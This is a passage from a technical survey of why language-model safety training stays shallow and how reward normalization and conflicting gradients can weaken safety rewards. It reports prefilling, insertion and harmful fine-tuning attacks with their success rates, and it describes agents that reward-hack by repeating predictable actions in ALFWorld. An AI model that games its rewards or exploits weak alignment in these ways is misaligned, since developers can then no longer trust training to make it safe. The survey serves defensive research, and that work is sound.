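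Whether the theorem describes real models depends on how small $\epsilon$ is. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but leveled off around 0.5, so they call this support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

The bound is useless at that level. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits never has a norm above $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). A direct calculation shows that the norm is at most $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$.

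| Probability of the next token | Theorem's bound, in units of $C$ | Direct bound, in units of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.0014 |

At 0.5, the direct bound is still half the maximum, far from a vanished gradient. But much of the remaining gradient may have little to do with safety. As Lyu and colleagues note, open-ended text usually has several equally good next words, so a late token can be uncertain only because the refusal could be worded differently.

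Small contributions from many late tokens can also add up. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 300 late tokens, the theorem's bound allows a late total of about $43C$, while five early tokens can contribute at most about $7C$. The longer the response, the smaller $\epsilon$ has to be for the early tokens to dominate.

The mechanism is still plausible, but it affects refusals and harmful answers differently. Late in a refusal, a small gradient means that the term is satisfied, because the model already gives the remaining tokens high probability. DPO also lowers the probability of harmful answers, and there a small gradient can leave the term inactive even though the harmful tokens are still likely. If the next harmful token has a probability of 0.99, the downward push on its logit has a strength of only 0.01, before DPO's own saturation factor shrinks it further. Ordinary refusal examples add no direct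 gradient at these positions, because none of them continues from a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position during an attack, not during safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and found much larger gradients at the first few tokens. Six fine-tuning steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The larger gradients fit the same mechanism, because an aligned model assigns low probability to a harmful opening but can predict much of what follows.

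They then changed the loss so that the gradient at a token shrinks as the token's probability rises above its probability under the aligned model. This constraint was strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. After full fine-tuning on the harmful answers, the attack succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% with the ordinary loss.

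### The incomplete-learning account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients at late positions, but they give a different reason for the weakness. They define the gradient magnitude at position $t$ as

$$\mathrm{GradMag}(t) = \left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\|_2$$

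and argue that it falls with position for two reasons. Late tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many loss terms.

Neither reason comes with a derivation, and the second doesn't match the definition, which counts only the gradient from position $t$'s own loss term. Bach and colleagues also report other quantities instead of measured GradMag values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at late ones. This drop is consistent with weak late gradients but doesn't show what causes them.

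Their other indicator is the number of "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful prompts with adversarial openings, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless prompts. They interpret these tokens as signs that safety training is unfinished. But two identical models would have no base-favored tokens, so a count of zero could mean that training changed nothing.

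The two accounts differ on whether a surprising token late in a response should produce a strong gradient. Lyu and colleagues attribute the weak gradient to the token being predictable, so an unexpected refusal at position 50 should produce a strong one. Bach and colleagues attribute it to the position itself, which would weaken the gradient even for a surprising token. Training on late refusals works, as described below, which fits the first account better, although nobody has compared the gradients directly.

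### Rewards for whole responses

Neither account covers reinforcement learning with one safety score for the whole response. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes this case. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ then contributes

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

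to the gradient of expected harm. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero. Young calls the position after which nothing affects the harm score the "harm horizon", and proves that the gradient is exactly zero beyond it.

Suppose a model always finishes any refusal or harmful answer it begins, so that its first words determine the harm score. Turning back halfway through a harmful answer would reduce the harm, but the model never does this, so the reward can't reinforce it. If the model occasionally turned back, it would get some gradient, at most proportional to the square root of how much the token at that position contributes to the variance of the harm score. Young's analysis is purely theoretical.

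Much of the signal in preference data may also be in the opening of a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on truncated responses and report that the features distinguishing preferred responses are often in the early tokens.

### Training the model to recover

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal in half of the cases. They also included ordinary requests to preserve usefulness. When the attack prefilled 5 tokens of a harmful answer, its success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The GCG attack's success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later tokens,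 and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Lyu and colleagues compared this remedy with their own. Their insertion attack starts with part of a refusal, adds the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Their remedy tries 32 insertion points per training example, chooses the one where the model most favors continuing the harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse from there. The table shows attack success on HEx-PHI with 50 harmful tokens.

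| Model | Refusals in training follow | Prefilling attack | Insertion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | The request alone | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | A harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | A harmful insertion | 11.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A harmful opening | 4.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A harmful insertion | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | A harmful opening | 13.5% | 17.0% |
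| Gemma-2-9b-it | A harmful insertion | 18.1% | 2.1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that training signal later in the response helps. Both runs used the same requests, refusals and safety weight, and differed only in the text before the refusal. The other rows suggest that position alone isn't enough. Training on harmful openings gave less protection against insertions, and on Gemma, training on insertions gave less protection against harmful openings.

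Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if no refusal keyword appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that apologized and then complied would count as safe, and the training rewards exactly those keywords. Their results cover only attack success, so they don't show whether the training made the model less useful.

Bach and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model, pushed further from the base model, and penalized large logits on the 100 tokens that the base model favored most. Human raters judged the responses to prefilling attacks on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Attack success fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by less than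 one point. Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery examples did almost as well on Llama-2, with an attack success rate of 0.8%.

So training on late refusals made these models harder to attack. It is less certain that stronger gradients at late positions were the reason, because none of these groups measured gradients by position during safety training, with and without the remedy. Bach and colleagues' penalty also isn't limited to late positions, so its success is little evidence about those positions in particular.

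### Monitoring by position

In this example, a safety term trains on 100-token refusals and a helpfulness term trains on 100-token answers. The table gives the average push on the correct token's logit, $1-p$.

| Token positions | Safety term | Helpfulness term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.800 | 0.080 |
| 11–100 | 0.002 | 0.080 |
| All 100 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

The first ten tokens account for 98% of the safety term's total, and the term contributes almost nothing after them. The overall averages don't show this because they are nearly equal for the safety and helpfulness terms. A developer would see it by logging the loss and gradient separately for, say, tokens 1–10, 11–50 and 51 onward.

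That chart alone doesn't show whether the term is satisfied or dormant. If the target is only to refuse ordinary harmful requests, the term may be satisfied at late positions. If the model should also recover from a harmful opening, the developer has to test that directly, for example by measuring how likely it is to start refusing after 0, 5, 20 and 50 tokens of a harmful answer. Young recommends measuring this probability at several positions because all positions share the same parameters. Training on early tokens can therefore change late predictions without making recovery more likely, so a high KL divergence at late positions doesn't prove that the model is safer there.

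The same test can show whether a remedy weakens at later tokens. Young proposes a penalty for failing to start a refusal after a harmful opening, with an optional discount $\gamma$ per token. At the optimum, a penalty with weight $\mu$ adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery at each token $t$ beyond the harm horizon. With $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, a base model's 1% recovery rate rises to 19% at token 10 but only to 1.5% at token 50.

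## How reward normalization can erase a safety reward

In reinforcement learning, the training code adds the safety score to the other rewards and converts the total into an advantage, which it uses to update the model. This conversion can remove the safety reward's influence even when the safety scores are accurate and their weight is far from zero.

### GRPO's advantage for a summed reward

Suppose each response in a GRPO group gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, and the developer gives safety a weight $w$. The total reward and the advantage of response $j$ are

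$$R_j = h_j + w s_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's total rewards. (The code usually adds a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to $\sigma_R$ so that it never divides by zero.) The advantage splits into a helpfulness part and a safety part:

$$A_j = \frac{h_j-\bar h}{\sigma_R} + \frac{w\,(s_j-\bar s)}{\sigma_R}$$

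The safety part depends on how far a response's safety score is from the group's average, not on the score itself, and it shrinks when the other rewards increase $\sigma_R$.

### Groups that are all safe or all unsafe

As with a single reward, a group gives no safety signal when all its responses get the same safety score, whether they are all safe or all unsafe, and whatever the safety weight. With a summed reward, the helpfulness scores still affect the update, so in an all-unsafe group it favors the most helpful unsafe response. If the prompt asks for help with a crime, that response may well be the most harmful one. The KL penalty, which GRPO applies outside the advantage, still acts, but it doesn't depend on the safety scores.

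Such groups are common when the model rarely answers a prompt safely. The table gives the probability that every response in a group is unsafe, assuming independent samples.

| Chance that one response is safe | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |

The safety reward is therefore least likely to affect training on the prompts where the model behaves worst. Larger groups help, and so does a graded safety score, which can give two unsafe responses different values. But with a graded score, dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify meaningless differences.

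### When another reward varies more

Even when the safety scores differ, a reward with a larger spread can drown them out. *MO-GRPO* proves that for large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of the reward's covariances with all the others. For uncorrelated rewards this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. A safety score of 0 or 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, whereas helpfulness on a ten-point scale can easily have one of 2 or 3.

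The correlation is negative when safe responses tend to be less helpful and the covariance outweighs the safety reward's variance. The safer responses in the group then tend to get lower advantages, even though safety has a positive weight.

*MO-GRPO* tests the theorem on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO training raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it into Japanese, and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons. When the code normalized each reward separately, the scores were 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred the trained model in 68.8% of comparisons.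 GRPO also raised readability and lowered accuracy in two other models, but the judge still preferred the trained versions of those models to the originals.

### Different outcomes with the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further loss of information. In a group of two responses with two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the totals can be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases. If the other response earns neither reward, a response that earns both gets no more credit than one that earns only one. With only two responses, the advantages depend only on which total is higher, so changing a reward's weight has no effect unless it changes that order.

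GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \frac{h_j-\bar h}{\sigma_h} + w\,\frac{s_j-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

In the two-response case, totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41, and totals of 0 and 1 give ±0.71. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch. The sums already average zero within each group, so this step changes their scale but not their signs or order. MO-GRPO uses the same formula with equal weights and no batch step.

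The difference matters most when an unsafe response is also the most helpful. Suppose four responses have helpfulness scores of 9, 5, 5 and 1 and safety scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, with $w = 1$. The totals are 9, 6, 6 and 2, with a mean of 5.75 and a population standard deviation of 2.49.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | GRPO advantage | Normalized helpfulness | Normalized safety | Sum, before any batch step |
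|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | +1.31 | +1.41 | −1.73 | −0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.51 | −1.41 | +0.58 | −0.84 |

Under GRPO, the unsafe response has the highest advantage, and the correlation between safety and advantage is −0.75. Normalizing each reward separately makes the unsafe response less likely and favors the two safe, moderately helpful responses.

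However, normalizing each reward separately doesn't help when the rewards conflict exactly. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses in which one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. GRPO gives all three responses zero advantage because their totals are equal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the two rewards' normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel. If every helpful response in a group is unsafe and every safe one is unhelpful, both methods therefore give zero advantages, and the group doesn't train the model toward safety.

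### GDPO's experiments

GDPO's experiments test whether a reward still has an effect when combined with others, though none of them uses a safety reward. For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. One reward was 0 or 1 depending on the output format, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 depending on how well the model's tool calls matched the correct ones. The table shows results on BFCL-v3, a function-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs.

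| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest. A more striking result came from the GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its correctness reward rose about as high as GDPO's, but its format reward never improved. The total reward kept rising even though the format reward, the smaller term, had no visible effect.

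Liu and colleagues attribute this to training instability. The difference in scale between the two rewards may be a more specific explanation. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between groups, though not the balance between two rewards within a group, because both are divided by the same number. In a group where every response gets the same correctness reward and only the format reward varies, division scales the format differences up to unit variance. Without it, those groups have little influence next to groups where correctness varies by several points. A training curve in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. Under ordinary GRPO on the same kind of task, the format reward stayed near zero while correctness was rising, and rose only after correctness had leveled off.

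The mathematics experiments in GDPO gave one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell somewhat, but correctness recovered better with GDPO. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% before training to 10.8% after GRPO and 6.5% after GDPO. GRPO did slightly better in some other comparisons, such as the 7B model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark (94.1% against 93.9%).

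In a coding task with three rewards, models trained with GRPO and GDPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO model produced fewer bugs and overlong answers. On CodeContests problems, both models passed 65.6% of tests, while 3.9% of the GRPO model's programs had bugs, compared with 2.5% of the GDPO model's.

### Weighting rewards by how much they vary

Giving every reward the same spread also magnifies noise in a reward that the model has nearly mastered. In an example from He and colleagues, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score become normalized values of 1.41, while a real difference in another reward becomes 1.73. The noise is then large enough to change which response ranks first.

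The SAW method weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the whole batch. It can adjust the weights in either GRPO or GDPO. On a later version of the function-calling benchmark, SAW raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% under GRPO and from 33.82% to 34.02% under GDPO.

This rule's effect on a safety reward depends on whether safe or unsafe responses are rare. Suppose helpfulness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its coefficient of variation is 0.5. If 1% of responses are safe, a 0-or-1 safety reward has a coefficient of about 10 and gets 95% of the weight. If 99% are safe, the coefficient is 0.1 and the safety reward gets about 17%. SAW therefore gives safety less weight when violations have become rare, on the assumption that the remaining variation is noise. But if the harm is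 rare and serious, the developer wants to train on that variation. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, and in the 99% case, a factor of five on safety would make the two weights equal.

SAW's weights also don't put rewards on a common scale under GRPO. If the four responses above made up the whole batch, the weights would be 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.58 for safety, and the unsafe response would still get an advantage of about +1.30.

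### Changing only the divisor

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the divisor, which becomes the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. This stops a reward with large values from dominating the divisor. But Hu and colleagues note that the result for each group is still GRPO's advantages multiplied by one positive number. The method can therefore change how much a group counts in the batch, but not which responses in the group training favors.

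This is a drawback when safety and helpfulness conflict. In the four-response example, their correlation is −0.82, so the divisor is $\sqrt{2 - 2(0.82)} \approx 0.61$ instead of 2.49. The unsafe response's advantage grows from +1.31 to about +5.4.

CorrGRPO still did well in a test with a real security reward. Hu and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. The agents received one reward for completing the task and another for resisting the attack, each either 0 or 1. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, attacks succeeded less often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO for all three models (5.5% versus 8.8%, 6.2% versus 13.5%, and 8.0% versus 13.9%). On held-out tasks from the training benchmark, attacks succeeded slightly more often with CorrGRPO for two of the three models, but all the rates were about 2%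 or lower. Because the two rewards used the same scale, these results provide little evidence about how CorrGRPO would handle a safety reward on a much smaller scale than the other rewards.

### Taking safety out of the sum

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to adding safety to the other rewards at all, because good performance can then make up for a safety failure. Normalizing each reward separately doesn't prevent this. If the four responses also had thoroughness scores that matched their helpfulness scores, and all three rewards had equal weights, the unsafe response would get 1.41 + 1.41 − 1.73 = +1.10, because the other two rewards together would outweigh the safety reward.

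T²-GRPO applies a safety veto after normalization. A safe conversation keeps its ordinary advantage, and an unsafe one gets −16 regardless of its other scores. Ordinary advantages stay within ±5, so an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one.

Song and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3.5-9B as a caregiver for simulated dementia patients. Violations included encouraging something dangerous and coercing an upset patient. A separate model judged 200 held-out scenarios, ten times each. The full method also replaces standard scores with ranks and adds a reward at every turn for calming the patient.

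| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the drop in violations. It slightly lowered the quality of care when used on its own, but didn't measurably lower it in the full method. The penalty was very large, so the comparison doesn't show that a veto works better than a normalized safety reward with a much higher weight.

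A veto also still acts when every response is unsafe, because the code applies it after subtracting the group mean. Each response then gets −16, whereas under GRPO and GDPO the safety reward would have no influence. These results don't isolate that benefit. Making every sampled response less likely doesn't teach the model what to do instead, so it would help to add refusal examples for such prompts.

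### Filters that drop uniform groups

To save computation, many training runs discard groups in which all responses got the same result. One widely used version is dynamic sampling, from a GRPO variant called DAPO. The effect of such a filter on a safety reward depends on which score it checks.

- A filter on the total reward keeps an all-unsafe group if the helpfulness scores differ. Training then favors the most helpful unsafe response, as it would without the filter.
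- A filter on the safety score drops that group and prevents this. It drops all-safe groups too, so the remaining data contains neither the prompts the model has mastered nor those on which it always fails.
- A filter on task success drops a group in which all responses solved the task, even if one of them did so unsafely. This throws away a real safety signal.

If the code replaces the dropped groups with new ones, the batch stays full and the curves look normal. The remaining groups' average safety score can be higher than the model's true average, because the prompts on which the model behaves least safely are missing. A developer can avoid this by recording the safety scores before the filter runs and counting the all-safe and all-unsafe groups separately.

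### When a weight cancels out

The same division that shrinks a safety reward in one group can enlarge a tiny reward to full size in another. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. It also predicted what it would observe next, and earned a small reward whenever its predictions became more accurate from one step to the next. This reward had a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, and its gains and losses canceled, so its total for an episode could never exceed 0.1. The same mathematics applies to any small reward added to a larger one, including a safety reward.

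Consider a group in which every attempt fails. All the attempts have the same task reward, so only the accumulated prediction score $u_i$ and a penalty $p_i$ for invalid actions can differ:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(u_i-\bar u)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma_{\lambda u-p}+\epsilon}$$

Wang's first proposition covers the case where the prediction reward varies much more than the penalty, that is, $\lambda\sigma_u \gg \max(\sigma_p,\epsilon)$. The denominator is then approximately $\lambda\sigma_u$, and $\lambda$ cancels:

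$$A_i \to \frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u}$$

Cutting the coefficient to a tenth leaves the advantages unchanged as long as the condition holds.

The second proposition covers the opposite case, where the prediction scores become nearly identical, so that $\lambda\sigma_u \ll \max(\sigma_p,\epsilon)$. The prediction reward's contribution then goes to zero, and the penalty determines the advantages if it still varies. So under this division, a term's influence depends on whether it varies within the group, and much less on the size of its coefficient.

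The experiments support the first proposition. Wang trained Qwen3-4B with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in the failed groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Advantages could be this large because the code normalized over every step in the group, up to 200 values. The collapsed agents had learned to repeat actions with predictable results instead of attempting the task. The table shows the average success rate over the last six checks for several ways of treating the advantages.

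| Prediction reward | Treatment of the advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| Yes | Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% |
| Yes | GRPO without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Yes | Prediction reward normalized separately and capped | 31.2% |
| Yes | Mean subtracted, no division | 51.6% |
| No | Mean subtracted, no division | 52.6% |

Most rows are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the collapse is clear. It also occurred with the 1.7B and 8B models. Three other algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation trained without collapsing. The GDPO-style treatment prevented the collapse but did worse than ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. A second GDPO-style run scored 42.2%, slightly above its own baseline, but on a larger final test both runs scored below their baselines.

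Training without division thus rescued Wang's agents but ruined the format reward in the GDPO experiment. Both results are consistent with how division works, which is to give full strength to whatever still varies in a group. This is good if what varies is a format or safety rule the model should learn, and bad if it is a score the model can exploit. A developer who removes the division to stabilize training should check that the safety reward hasn't become too small to affect the model.

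A second study gives weaker evidence of the same effect. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a length penalty on wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong and only length varies, the penalty's weight $\beta$ cancels in the same way as $\lambda$. Runs with $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 all collapsed, from 88.8% accuracy to between 62% and 66%. But one of two runs without the penalty also collapsed, to 59.6%, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues also state that the advantage grows without limit as the answers become equally long, but in their own calculation two wrong answers of different lengths always have advantages of size 1. Only the factor by which GRPO magnifies the difference in length grows without limit.

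### An early-warning rule

None of the later remedies that Wang tried revived a collapsed agent. Removing the division 70 steps after one agent's success rate first reached zero changed nothing, since with every attempt failing there was no task reward left to learn from. Early detection is therefore valuable. Wang's rule raises an alarm once three things have happened in a run:

1. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, has declined.
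2. Prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95.
3. The average episode has reached at least 95% of the maximum length.

Wang set the thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then applied the rule to 14 others. Three of those collapsed, and the rule flagged them 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. Among the 11 runs that didn't collapse, it raised one alarm, on an agent that later scored below the baseline in a fuller test. Entropy alone would have been unreliable because it also fell in runs that were improving.

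With only three collapses to test on, a rule that catches just 40% of collapses would still catch all three about 6% of the time. Two of the 11 healthy runs had also influenced the rule's design, and Wang never scored the runs that finished later.

The rule doesn't transfer directly to a safety reward because it detects a model that is exploiting an added reward, and its thresholds are specific to this game. The share of groups in which every attempt failed is easier to adapt. It rose to 100% in the collapsed runs where Wang logged it, but fell to about 25% in healthy ones. For a safety reward, the equivalent is the share of groups in which every response is unsafe.

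### When changing the weight changes training

The effect of a higher safety weight depends on what varies within the group.

| Within the group | GRPO on the summed reward | Each reward normalized first, then weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All safety scores are equal | No effect | No effect |
| Only the safety scores differ | Almost no effect, because the weight cancels | The group counts for more in the batch |
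| Safety and other rewards differ | The balance shifts, but only slightly if the other rewards have a much larger spread | The balance shifts in proportion to the weight |
| Safety already dominates | Little further effect | Little further effect after the batch step |

The four-response example shows how far the weight may have to rise under GRPO.

| Safety weight | GRPO advantage of the unsafe response |
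|---|---|
| 0 | +1.41 |
| 1 | +1.31 |
| 4 | +0.58 |
| 5.33 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.35 |
| Very large | −1.73 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 barely changes the unsafe response's advantage. That response keeps the highest total until the weight passes 4, and training starts to discourage it only above 5.33. With separate normalization, training starts to discourage it above 0.82. A developer can run this calculation on logged scores before training.

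The calculation covers one update, and the effect over a whole run can be smaller. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They explain that the model maximizes an easy reward almost regardless of its weight. Refusing everything is an easy way to earn a safety reward, so moderately lowering its weight may not reduce excessive refusal much.

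Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. With GDPO, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. After that change, adjusting the weight had a steady, predictable effect.

A developer could likewise count helpfulness only when a response is safe. In the four-response example, the unsafe response's total falls from 9 to 0, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.35 with the safety weight still at 1. If every response in a group is unsafe, the safety reward still provides no training signal, but every total is 0, so training no longer favors the most helpful unsafe response.

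## When other objectives cancel or outweigh the safety gradient

A safety term can have a large gradient and still fail to change the model. The other objectives act on the same parameters and may push them in the opposite direction or push much harder.

### How a combined step changes the safety loss

Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of the task loss and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the safety loss, which has weight $w$. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that a small step to lower one loss raises the other. For a small combined step with learning rate $\eta$, the safety loss changes by about

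$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}},\; g_{\text{task}} + w\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle = -\eta\,\big(w\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2 + \langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{task}}\rangle\big)$$

The squared norm is the progress the safety term makes on its own. The inner product is how much the task adds to that progress or takes away from it. If the inner product is negative and large enough to cancel the squared norm, the safety loss stops falling.

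Suppose $g_{\text{task}} = (3, -2)$, $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 2)$ and $w = 1$. The inner product of the two gradients is −4 and the squared norm of the safety gradient is 4, so the two effects cancel and the safety loss doesn't change. The gradients sum to (3, 0), so the update doesn't move the second parameter, which is the only one that affects safety. Without the safety term, the safety loss would rise by $4\eta$ at each such step. The term is still offsetting the task gradient, and a developer who deleted it because the safety loss was flat would make the model less safe.

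A stalled term, unlike an idle one, responds to changes in its weight. With $w = 2$, the combined gradient is (3, 2), so the safety loss falls by $4\eta$ and the task loss falls by $5\eta$ instead of $9\eta$.

Full cancellation doesn't require the gradients to point in opposite directions. Dividing by the norms shows that the safety loss stalls when the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\phi = -\frac{w\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|}$$

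A task gradient of the same length as the safety gradient cancels the safety gradient's effect only if the two point in exactly opposite directions. If the task gradient is 20 times longer, a cosine of −0.05 is enough, although on a chart the two gradients would look unrelated. The cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether a conflict is serious.

### Projecting the conflict away

Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of a gradient before the update. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply it to services that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. When the customer's gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ conflicts with the gradient $g_{\text{align}}$ from a small set of safety examples, SafeGrad subtracts the part that points against safety:

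$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{user}}, g_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{align}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{align}}, \qquad g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The corrected gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient, so to first order it no longer affects the safety loss. Since the correction only adds a multiple of $g_{\text{align}}$, gradient surgery amounts to raising the safety weight above its ordinary value $\rho$ at each step, by just enough to offset the conflict. It has no effect when the safety gradient is zero. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step separately, can bring back some of the conflict.

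Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient, which fell from 0.02 with no harmful data to −0.05 at 25%, −0.09 at 50% and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. By the formula above, a cosine of −0.16 stalls an equally weighted safety term only if the customer's gradient is at least six times as long as the safety gradient.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 customer examples, mostly for classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, with 100 safety examples as protection. The table shows the share of responses to 1,000 harmful prompts that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

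| Harmful share of the customer's data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 34.9% | 51.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 16.7% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

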